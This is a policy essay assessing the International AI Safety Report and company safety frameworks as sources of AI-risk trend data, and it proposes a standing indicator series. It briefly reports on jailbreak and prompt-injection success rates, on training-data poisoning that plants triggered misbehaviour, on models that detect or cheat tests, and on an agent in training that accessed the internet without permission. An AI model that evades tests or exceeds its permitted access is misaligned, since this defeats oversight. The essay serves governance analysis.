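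The history of the unemployment figure gives little support to the idea that AI is to blame. Employ America, a think tank, notes that recent graduates already had a higher unemployment rate than other workers before the pandemic, and that the gap has grown since early 2021. Even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A general slowdown in hiring would explain that rise better than AI does.

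This is good evidence against AI as the main cause of youth unemployment, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect in particular occupations. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and the payroll data show young people's employment growing in occupations less exposed to AI. The unemployment rate could therefore stay flat even if AI had closed off many of the jobs that graduates wanted.

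To see such a shift, researchers need employment data by both age and occupation, which official sources provide poorly. The monthly household survey includes too few young people in each occupation. The American Community Survey is larger but appears only once a year, and the Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration for the 2024 edition, which affects comparisons of job totals with earlier years. Government payroll records show a pattern by age and industry similar to the one in ADP's records, but each industry includes many occupations, from receptionists to engineers.

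Data from other countries have similar gaps. According to Bank of Korea research cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), employment of people aged 15–29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The losses are heavily concentrated in those industries, but AI may not explain all of them, because the period starts five months before ChatGPT's release and South Korea's young population is shrinking.

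None of these figures measures whether an employer uses AI. Studies that measure AI use tend to find little harm. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms. Among those that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But firms with money to spend on AI are often growing, and they might have hired even more beginners without it. Their success could also reduce employment at competitors, which a study of the firms that adopted AI would miss.

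The economist Jed Kolko called the research "collectively inconclusive", according to 6abc, and that still seems right about the cause of the 19% gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all employment, month by month, with each worker's age and occupation. Such data would show whether the gap exists outside ADP's clients. Explaining the gap would also require records of when each employer adopted AI and who works from home, and researchers would still have to work out what those employers would have done without AI.

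## Company safety frameworks and technical safeguards

The Second Key Update found that at least 12 companies had published Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which are plans for managing AI risks, and that the number had more than doubled during 2025. Most of the trigger-based measures that might ease the evidence dilemma come from these frameworks. The count is the closest thing the Report has to a regular measure of how companies respond to risk, but it only tracks published documents. It does not change if a company weakens its framework, ignores it or makes large sacrifices to follow it.

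### From a capability to a safeguard

A typical framework connects a capability, a threshold, a test and a safeguard. OpenAI's framework is a fairly clear example, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes it at length.

OpenAI names a capability to track, such as help with biological and chemical weapons, and sets two thresholds for it. A model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests its models for signs that they have reached this level. If one has, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The second threshold, "Critical", covers worse cases, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, even for a model it does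 not plan to release.

Most of these steps depend on the judgement of the developer's own staff, who decide what counts as meaningful help and when a risk is small enough. The 2026 edition states that no established mechanism exists for validating such decisions before release. It also states that frameworks rarely contain explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

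Sometimes a test can't establish whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the threshold had not formally required one.

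Companies also attach different promises to similar labels. These are the responses at the top levels of five frameworks, as Bengio and colleagues summarised them in the 2026 edition:

| Company | Level | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet the Critical standard |
| Microsoft | High or Critical | Further review and mitigations |
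| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | No public release without appropriate mitigations |
| NVIDIA | Highest of five risk scores | Detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, for example NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee |

A "Critical" rating would mean an immediate stop at Meta but, initially, more review at Microsoft. The count doesn't reflect this difference, because it includes each company once.

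### What the number twelve counts

The Second Key Update counts 12 companies that had published or announced a framework in any year, while the 2026 edition counts 12 that published or updated one in 2025. The matching totals are a coincidence, or perhaps a mistake. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the frameworks, records later updates for only four of the 12 companies, so the 2026 wording is correct only if the other eight frameworks all first appeared in 2025.

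More importantly, the growth had already happened by March 2025, when METR (2025) listed the same twelve companies, so the count did not change for the rest of the year. Meanwhile, several developers rewrote their frameworks to cover risks such as manipulation and misalignment, and three of them applied stronger safeguards to new models because of biological risk. The count does not reflect these changes, which were probably the year's most important developments in company risk management.

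The earlier jump came largely from companies keeping a promise to publish frameworks. Sixteen companies made it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to METR's index, twelve of the twenty have published frameworks, six have not (among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI), and IBM and Samsung have published documents of a different kind. Comparing the twelve with the full list of signatories lets readers see which companies are missing. None of the twelve is Chinese, and the count leaves out the separate safety pledges that seventeen Chinese companies made in December 2024.

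The number of frameworks is also weak evidence of their quality. METR looked for nine elements in each document and found that all twelve described some safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Only nine had capability thresholds, and only eight had conditions for halting development. In METR's table, only six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The comparison covers only what companies have written, and METR adds that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing it.

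There is hardly any outside evidence on whether companies comply with their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition that most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and nobody carries out standardised external audits. The existing evidence comes mainly from the companies. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and listed several lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

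Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its lapses, and its reason for the longer interval is sensible. But outsiders learned of the lapses only because the company told them, and it responded to one missed deadline partly by relaxing the deadline.

Companies' record on earlier promises is another reason for caution. The Second Key Update cites a study of how far AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft, yet METR found that eleven of the twelve frameworks promise such protection.

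### How well the safeguards hold

Frameworks can reduce harm only if their safeguards work. Developers usually combine several, a strategy called defence-in-depth. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, and watch for misuse after release.

Suppose three such layers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same attacks tend to get past every layer, the figure could be close to one in ten. Real systems probably fall in between. Research in the Second Key Update shows that sophisticated attacks aimed at each layer in turn can defeat several layers.

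The closest thing to trend data is a chart of prompt injection, in which attackers give a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. The chart shows how often attackers succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between spring 2024 and summer 2025. The success rate fell over time but was still around half. The 2026 edition has the same chart with the dates moved by a month, but it adds no new measurement because both versions use the same two sources, a public competition and an Anthropic system card. Both sources carry the asterisk that marks company evidence.

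The allowance of ten attempts matters a great deal. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, a 50% rate over ten attempts would mean

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.067.

If attempts were independent and each failed 93% of the time, a hundred attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. A company could truthfully describe the same safeguard as 93% effective or as nearly useless against an attacker who keeps trying. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failure and some requests are much harder than others, but comparisons over time still have to use the same number of attempts.

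The attack success rate may fall because newer models are more robust in general, or because their developers trained them on known attacks. This practice, called adversarial training, is standard, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers keep finding new attacks. Participants in the competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. That count doesn't give a success rate without the number of failed attempts, but it does show that more than a few unusual tricks work.

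In one study, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts, regardless of the model's size. Larger models generally learn from more data, so if that number stays roughly constant, a developer can't assume a model is safe because harmful material is a tiny share of the total. Filtering dangerous topics out of the data before training looks promising, especially for models that anyone can download. It seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text.

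Downloadable models also limit what the other safeguards can achieve. The Second Key Update says that these models are less than a year behind the leading closed models and that the methods for protecting them are immature. Filters on a closed model may therefore delay misuse by only months.

None of this evidence measures the harm that safeguards prevented. A developer can learn something about the filter from an attack that fails in a test, but not whether a real criminal would have given up, tried again or switched to another model.

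### Anthropic removes its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if progress outruns the safety procedures.

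Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the result could be "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

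The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of those reports. In April, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Outsiders will probably learn more about Anthropic's models under this policy than under the old one, but the company has promised less about what it will do with the information.

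The blogger TheZvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and he asked why other companies should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might shift business and influence to less careful rivals. But that was equally true in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can drop the promise because of competition, policymakers shouldn't have given it much weight. It is still better for a company that no longer expects to keep a promise to say so than to break it quietly.

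The Report's count did not change. METR's tally of frameworks with conditions for halting development would presumably fall from eight to seven, but the total stayed at twelve. Anthropic has issued eight versions of its policy, four of them between February and May 2026, and they count as one framework. Some of the smaller edits matter too. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its "AI Safety Level 3" security had to withstand.

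### The pauses of August and September

Six months after removing the commitment, Anthropic paused some training anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was consistent with the new policy, because Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

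After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went further. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 1 September it gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

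OpenAI had promised to halt development at the "Critical" level only until its safeguards met the Critical standard. OpenAI itself judged whether they did, and it evidently decided that they did, so going ahead did not necessarily break the promise. The sequence of pause, stronger controls, designation and limited release may show that the framework worked as intended, or that the company was reacting to an embarrassing break-in and would have done much the same without a framework. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

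Later in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering tool use by its most capable models, after an agent in training accessed the internet without permission. Again, the immediate cause was an incident rather than a test score crossing a threshold.

The two companies' behaviour suggests that a written pause clause is a poor predictor of whether a company will pause. Anthropic paused some training after dropping its general commitment to pause, while OpenAI, which still had a conditional commitment, paused more. Incidents seem to have mattered more than the clauses. The pauses were partial, mostly lasted weeks, and happened when both companies had reason to slow down, so each risked losing less ground to competitors. They don't show what either company would do if it had to stop for a year while a rival continued. A useful record of each pause would give its start and end dates, the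 models and activities covered, the reason, and what the company required of itself before resuming.

### Reporting laws as a source of data

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on companies' voluntary safety frameworks.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Where such a law applies, the number of frameworks will mostly reflect how many companies it covers. Readers will learn more by comparing successive versions of a framework to see which thresholds or promises have changed. The duty to comply gives a regulator grounds to act when a company ignores its own rules. But the duty seems to cover only the current framework, so a company could weaken the text first and then comply with it.

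The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, is more specific about what a framework should contain. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. That should keep a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. The Code is voluntary, and only six of the twelve companies with frameworks appear in the 2026 edition's list of signatories, which dates from December 2025. Mistral AI is also on the list, although METR's index records no framework from it.

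Both SB 53 and the Code include incident reporting, which could eventually supply the regular figures the Report lacks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developers registering from November 2026, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026). Registration would at least provide an official total for calculating what share of developers comply.

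Early incident totals, like the OECD's count of news stories, could rise without any increase in harm. Legal definitions also differ, so the same event could count as an incident in California but not in the EU. Outside researchers can't use reports that regulators don't publish, so the value of incident reporting to them depends largely on whether authorities release totals at fixed intervals and under unchanging rules.

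At least 20 developers have published voluntary reports through the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme set up by the G7. The Second Key Update cites an OECD analysis of 20 participating organisations, which found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. If legally required reports have the same gap, regulators will know in detail which safeguards companies use, but not whether those safeguards prevent harm.

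## Whether the Report can serve as a standing series of indicators

Reporting laws may eventually give policymakers regular official figures, but for now anyone who wants to follow AI risks over time depends heavily on the Report. The Report doesn't claim to do this job well, and describes itself as a static snapshot of a fast-moving field. In 2026 it advised policymakers to monitor concrete indicators of progress but didn't list them. Parts of such a list already exist, mostly outside the Report.

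### Seven tests of a series

A series of indicators is useful if somebody measures the same thing in the same way, from the same source and at regular intervals. Each new publication should repeat the earlier values, explain any revisions to them, and give the uncertainty. It should also be clear in advance which value would matter, because people who already know a result can easily decide that it was harmless or alarming all along.

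The table applies these tests to the best measure in each of the six cases, whoever publishes it. This makes the Report look better than its own contents would, because it often repeats only one or two values from a measure. Deepfake crime and early-career jobs get separate rows because their sources are so different.

| Measure | Same definition | Same source | Regular dates | Earlier values repeated | Revisions explained | Uncertainty given | Threshold in advance |
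|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length (METR) | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biological risk (company tests) | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Test awareness (separate studies) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hacking task length (AISI) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Deepfake incidents (OECD) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
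| Early-career jobs gap (payroll data) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Company frameworks (count) | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |

Another reader might grade some of these one step higher or lower. METR gets "partly" for its definition because it replaced its set of tasks in January 2026, but it rescored older models on the new set, which is the right way to handle such a change. The OECD changed how its monitor classifies events and is still reclassifying older ones. The Stanford researchers switched to a simpler calculation for the jobs gap and reported an earlier value calculated the same way.

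The better rows each have one organisation or research team that maintains the numbers. In the weaker rows, the evidence comes from unconnected studies or from companies that each use their own tests. Unfortunately, the weaker rows include biological weapons and test awareness, where nobody wants to wait for observed harm.

Only the OECD's count appears on regular dates. METR and AISI publish when there is a new model and they have time to test it. That is a sensible way to measure capabilities, but it makes missing values hard to interpret. A value may be missing because no important model came out, because the testers were busy, or because the model cheated too much to be measured.

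The column for thresholds is the emptiest. The biological row gets a "partly" because the companies' safety frameworks set danger levels in advance, but these are verbal descriptions that a company can rewrite, as Anthropic did with CB-2. (OpenAI has similar levels for hacking, but nobody has attached them to AISI's series.)

The Report can set thresholds for its own judgements without breaking its rule against policy recommendations. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. They could have named results that would change their minds, such as agents working unsupervised for a day across several networks. Readers could then have checked the judgement against the Hugging Face break-in in July without waiting for another edition.

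A measure can do well on these tests and still be a poor guide to harm. The OECD's count does as well as any other row, but it measures news coverage more than harm to victims. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues is probably the most informative single result on its subject, though it is not a series. A government that funded only well-kept series might end up with excellent records of something other than harm.

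Some figures in the Report look like a trend but aren't one. The 2026 edition's list of key developments gives at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. A few pages later, the introduction says that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. In July, a UN panel put the weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. The increase across these figures isn't evidence of very rapid growth, because the first two come from the same document and all three describe slightly different groups.

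The 2026 edition does better with task length. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents can reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, "up from under 10 minutes a year ago". Both values are in the same unit, so the reader can check them against the stated trend of doubling every seven months. At that rate, task length grows 3.3-fold in a year, which puts the earlier value at about nine minutes.

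### What the 2026 edition stopped covering

A series can also end because the publication drops its subject. In a footnote to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues noted that the previous edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks, meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The Report explains the change by arguing that a careful review is most valuable where scientific understanding is thinnest, because the evidence dilemma is most acute there. The change was also meant to complement work on the broader effects of AI, including that of the UN's scientific panel. As a precedent, the Report cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which emphasised risks at the frontier but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. Bengio adds in his foreword that the decision followed extensive consultation.

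These are good reasons to narrow a review, but the change makes trends harder to follow because it removes some of the subjects that are easiest to measure and keeps the hardest ones. Electricity and water use have standard units, and researchers can, at least in principle, run the same bias test on every new model.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out 17 months after the 2025 edition, so the UN panel didn't take over the dropped subjects straight away. It discusses discrimination and privacy, and it mentions copyright as a legal question that data centre investors need settled. On the environment, the panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody measures and reports energy, water and emissions in a standard way across the whole life of an AI system. It plans a separate brief on this. The panel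 chose its own evidence for this new assessment, so a reader can't treat it as a direct continuation of the 2025 chapters.

The 2025 edition had already restructured the interim report and added subjects such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The three long publications therefore have three different structures.

The 2026 edition could have narrowed its scope and still kept some continuity by including one page listing the last known values for the dropped subjects and who now tracks them.

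### How fast the figures age

How much a figure's age matters depends on how fast the thing it measures changes. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then in *m* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*).

The 2026 edition uses a doubling time of seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The United Nations panel gives a range of four to seven months. The table applies both ends of that range to evidence of different ages, using the timing of past publications.

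| Age of the evidence | When a reader faces it | Growth at seven-month doubling | Growth at four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | The day a full edition comes out | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10 months | Just before the first Key Update of 2025 | 2.7-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 12 months | A year after the cut-off | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 14 months | Just before the next full edition | 4-fold | 11-fold |

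The 2026 edition covered evidence published before December 2025, so that evidence was about a year old by December 2026. Over that year, a task length of 30 minutes would have grown to about 98 minutes at the slower rate and four hours at the faster one. In May, METR measured just over three hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, although part of the increase came from METR's own revisions.

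These factors describe task length, and there is no good reason to apply them to risk, since an AI that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. They also don't work for scores with a ceiling, though such scores can become just as outdated. In the February 2026 edition, GPT-5 scored about 25% on FrontierMath. By July, the United Nations panel reported a best score of 88% on the benchmark's first three tiers. Anyone who had read only the February edition would have thought that AI still failed on most of these problems.

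Other figures go out of date slowly. The jobs gap in the payroll data widened by four points in eleven months, so an annual value is good enough for most purposes. A standing series would therefore need different schedules for different indicators, which is awkward for a report that updates everything at once.

The two Key Updates help less than evenly spaced ones would, because both came out late in 2025, shortly before the next full edition. If an edition or update came out every six months, with the same two-month delay, the Report's evidence would never be more than about eight months old. Task length could then grow at most 2.2-fold or fourfold, depending on the growth rate, before readers got a new value.

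Key Updates cover only selected subjects, and better timing would not fix that. When an update leaves out a subject, readers can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody checked. Each update could repeat a fixed table, including unchanged rows, in perhaps two pages. The table would give the series a place to report "no change since January", which is useful information it currently has no place for.

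### What other bodies publish

The UN panel seems the most natural body to produce a permanent series. The General Assembly established it in 2025, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations report describes the panel as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. The report also states that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", which goes further than admitting that reviews go out of date. The next annual report should inform a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

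But so far the panel has produced another synthesis. Its benchmark chart uses Epoch AI's data, and its figure for young American workers in exposed jobs, a relative decline of roughly 15%, comes from a 2025 version of the payroll study, which now gives 19%. The panel has no fixed list of indicators either. In its press release, the United Nations promises thematic briefs "as AI evolves", so they could easily have the same gaps as the Key Updates. The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so any series on hacking or biological weapons would be incomplete.

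The panel is also not a fully independent check on the Report. Bengio leads both, and two of the Report's Senior Advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are panel members. The overlap probably makes cooperation easier, but agreement between the panel's document and the Report doesn't count as two separate opinions.

The panel may contribute most to this question by criticising existing measurements. It counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs, as the Report does when it counts company safety frameworks. The panel also calls for continuous measurement after release, using incident reports, users' accounts and anonymised data on how people use AI. But AI companies have no common standard for sharing such data without exposing their users, and developers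 can't see what people do with downloaded models.

The Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI, is closer to a standing series. It counts the "notable" models each country produces. Bengio and colleagues used its figures for 2024, when the United States produced 64.5% of them, China 24.2% and the rest of the world 12.3%. For 2025, the United Nations panel gives 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 13 from elsewhere, or about 55%, 33% and 12%. Together, these figures suggest that the American share fell by more than nine points in a year while the Chinese share rose by almost as much.

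That would be an important trend, and a reader of either report alone would miss it. But the figures need care, because the three shares for 2024 add up to 101%, which is more than rounding can explain. The totals for recent years may also rise later, since one way for a model to become notable is to collect over 1,000 citations, which takes time. Taking both years from the newest edition of the Index would be safer than combining values from two reports.

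The UK AI Security Institute tests models itself for its Frontier AI Trends Report, so it can keep its method steady and doesn't have to wait for others to publish. But a single government runs the institute, and outsiders can't easily repeat its tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep tracking progress when models score too close to the maximum on one benchmark for it to tell them apart. But the score has no natural unit, so most people would need an explanation to understand a ten-point rise, whereas they can picture a task that takes half an hour.

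All these sources provide much better evidence of what AI can do than of whom it has harmed. Combining them would give a policymaker fairly good leading indicators of capabilities but very little information about victims.

### The climate indicators as a model

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes thorough assessments, but they appear years apart. In 2023, a group of researchers began updating some of the key figures every year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) tracks twelve sets of indicators, from greenhouse gas emissions to sea level. It is the fourth update, according to the journal's notice (Earth System Science Data, 2026).

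The updates closely follow methods that the IPCC examined in its last assessment. When the researchers change a method, they record the change and usually say how much difference it makes. This year, for example, they replaced one of the three satellite records of sea level. They recalculated the whole satellite period back to 1993 so that the old and new years would match, and reported that the replacement added 0.3 millimetres to the estimates for 2018–2024. The standard scale for measuring carbon dioxide had also changed since the IPCC's assessment, which raised recent readings by about 0.18 parts per million, so they converted the older values to the new scale. A summary table sets the headline figures beside those in the IPCC's assessment and lists the changes in method.

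They also show what to do when experts disagree about what to count. For global emissions in 2023, Forster and colleagues give three totals:

| Convention | Emissions in 2023 (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|
| The IPCC's method | 56.3 |
| The same, with some additional sources and sinks | 57.9 |
| National inventories | 45.7 |

The lowest total differs mainly because governments count the carbon that forests absorb on managed land. Each total has a name and a stated purpose, so readers can tell which one a politician is quoting. METR took a similar approach when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Report could do the same for contested figures such as the jobs gap.

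The data and code are public, and the researchers can add an indicator without dropping the others. This year they added the number of days with marine heatwaves.

The most obvious limit of the analogy is that AI capabilities change much faster than the climate. Carbon dioxide rose by 15.6 parts per million between 2019 and 2025, to 425.6, or by about 0.6% a year, so last year's value is still accurate enough for almost any decision. An annual paper on task length could be wrong by a factor of eight before the next one came out.

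A more serious difference is that AI researchers lack stable things to measure. AI benchmarks become less useful over time, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. By contrast, a part per million means the same every year, and measuring the atmosphere doesn't change it.

Physics also connects the climate indicators, since emissions raise greenhouse gas concentrations, which raise temperatures. Forster and colleagues could therefore attribute to human activity 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C rise in average temperature between 1850–1900 and 2016–2025. Nobody can yet say how much of the jobs gap is due to AI and how much to remote work, or how much a higher score on a virology test raises the chance of an attack.

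The climate researchers could also start from methods the IPCC had already assessed. The Report has never had a settled set of measures, so somebody would have to choose and defend them before annual updates could begin. That would probably take longer than the updates themselves, because every choice would favour somebody's view of which risks matter.

Finally, the climate updates draw on over 40 global datasets, many of them from public monitoring networks, whereas AI researchers often need a company's permission to see how people use its models or to test a model before release. But Forster and colleagues warn that funding cuts and political decisions threaten satellites, weather balloons and much of the ocean monitoring behind their indicators. If climate monitoring is at risk after decades of work, a new series of AI indicators may not survive a change of government.

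AI researchers can copy the record-keeping straight away, because a table of old and new values, with a reason for each change, doesn't require a theory of how AI causes harm.

### A specimen entry

The entry below is an invented example of one row in a standing series. It covers deepfake sexual abuse, because a survey can measure it without help from AI companies. It starts from the 10-country survey in which 2.2% of people reported such abuse.

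| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Adults harmed by AI-generated intimate images |
| Type of evidence | Observed harm |
| Definition | Share of adults who say that, in the past 12 months, someone made or shared AI-generated intimate images of them without their consent |
| Source | A new random sample of 16,000 adults in the same 10 countries each time, from one university or statistical agency |
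| Schedule | Interviews every second March, starting in 2027; results by 30 September of the same year |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval with every value, and the share of people who declined to answer |
| Revision rule | Old values stay in the table. If the wording changes, half the sample gets the old question and half the new one in that round, and a note gives the reason |
| Threshold | If the share rises by half or more between two rounds, the next edition reviews the evidence in full |
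| Question to resolve | Will the 2029 share be at least 1.5 times the 2027 share? The published figures decide; the question is void if no results appear by the end of 2029 |

The existing figure covers a person's whole past, so it can keep rising even if the amount of abuse stays the same, because each year adds new victims to the old ones. The definition therefore covers only 12 months. Interviewers could also ask the old question, to allow comparison with the 2.2%.

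The threshold depends on what the survey can detect. Suppose 1% of respondents, or 160 people, report abuse in the first round. A rise by half would bring the number to 240. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 40 people, so it would be a poor explanation for a difference of 80. Real surveys are somewhat less precise than this calculation assumes, because they can't draw perfectly random samples.

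No revision rule can fix the usual gaps in victim surveys, such as missing people who don't know that the images exist. But these gaps would be much the same in each round, at least over a few years, so the trend would be more trustworthy than the level.

An entry for a capability would also have to name the version of the test, the computing budget for each attempt and the rule for counting cheating. When testers replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same models once, much as the climate researchers converted the old carbon dioxide readings. The schedule would have to be quarterly or faster. The series would also need a rule for models that reach the limit of the test, probably to publish "at least 16 hours" instead of a precise but unreliable number.

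Questions that outsiders can resolve would also let readers check the writers' expectations. The 2026 Report includes forecasts for FrontierMath that anyone can check, but most of its judgements about risks have no date or number. If the writers published a probability for each question in the series, readers could see after a few editions whether the writers tend to overestimate or underestimate risks.

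### Where the series should live

The case for keeping the Report as a synthesis is strong. It draws on over 100 experts to weigh different kinds of evidence and show where experts disagree. Producing a standing series would instead take a small permanent team that repeats the same routine measurements every quarter. If the Report also produced those measurements, it would have to judge the quality of its own data.

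At least one government-level review has used the Report in this limited way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) built directly on the Report for its account of the science, and noted that the Report shows where experts disagree as well as agree. To fill the gaps in the evidence, California's reviewers looked beyond the Report to public transparency, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events. The work is divided similarly in climate science, where the annual updates stay close to the IPCC's methods but don't attempt its comprehensive assessment.

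A series published outside the Report, however, may lack authority. METR is a small research organisation and AISI belongs to one government, and either can change its priorities at any time. Governments that distrust Britain or the United States may ignore figures from these organisations. The Report's advisory panel includes nominees from China, Saudi Arabia and France, so a figure in the Report is harder to dismiss as one country's opinion. Some governments also seem to want more numbers. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that global risk management frameworks have "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

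Because the sources are scattered, there is also nobody responsible for the whole list. METR will keep measuring task length because that is its work, but no organisation has a similar reason to repeat the deepfake survey or to measure test awareness in the same way across companies. The existing series mostly cover what their owners find interesting or what companies let them see.

A compromise seems best, with other organisations doing the measuring and the Report keeping a fixed annex of perhaps a dozen indicators. The annex would give each indicator's definition, source, earlier values and any revisions, along with the result that would change the writers' assessment. The Key Updates would reprint the annex with new values. None of this would require the writers to recommend a policy. Agreeing on the indicators would be difficult with so many reviewers, but the writers already make similar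 choices when they decide which charts to print.

The UN panel could keep such an annex instead. Its standing mandate is an advantage, since the Report depends on continued support from the governments that back it. But the panel covers a much broader subject and has yet to publish its first full annual report. The Report already has the specialists and two full editions to compare. If the Report's next edition included the annex, the UN panel could take it over later without breaking the series, as long as the definitions stayed the same.

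Either way, somebody would still have to pay to measure the indicators that nobody measures now. The deepfake survey would need funding for at least two rounds in advance, because a single round would only add another snapshot and could not show a trend.
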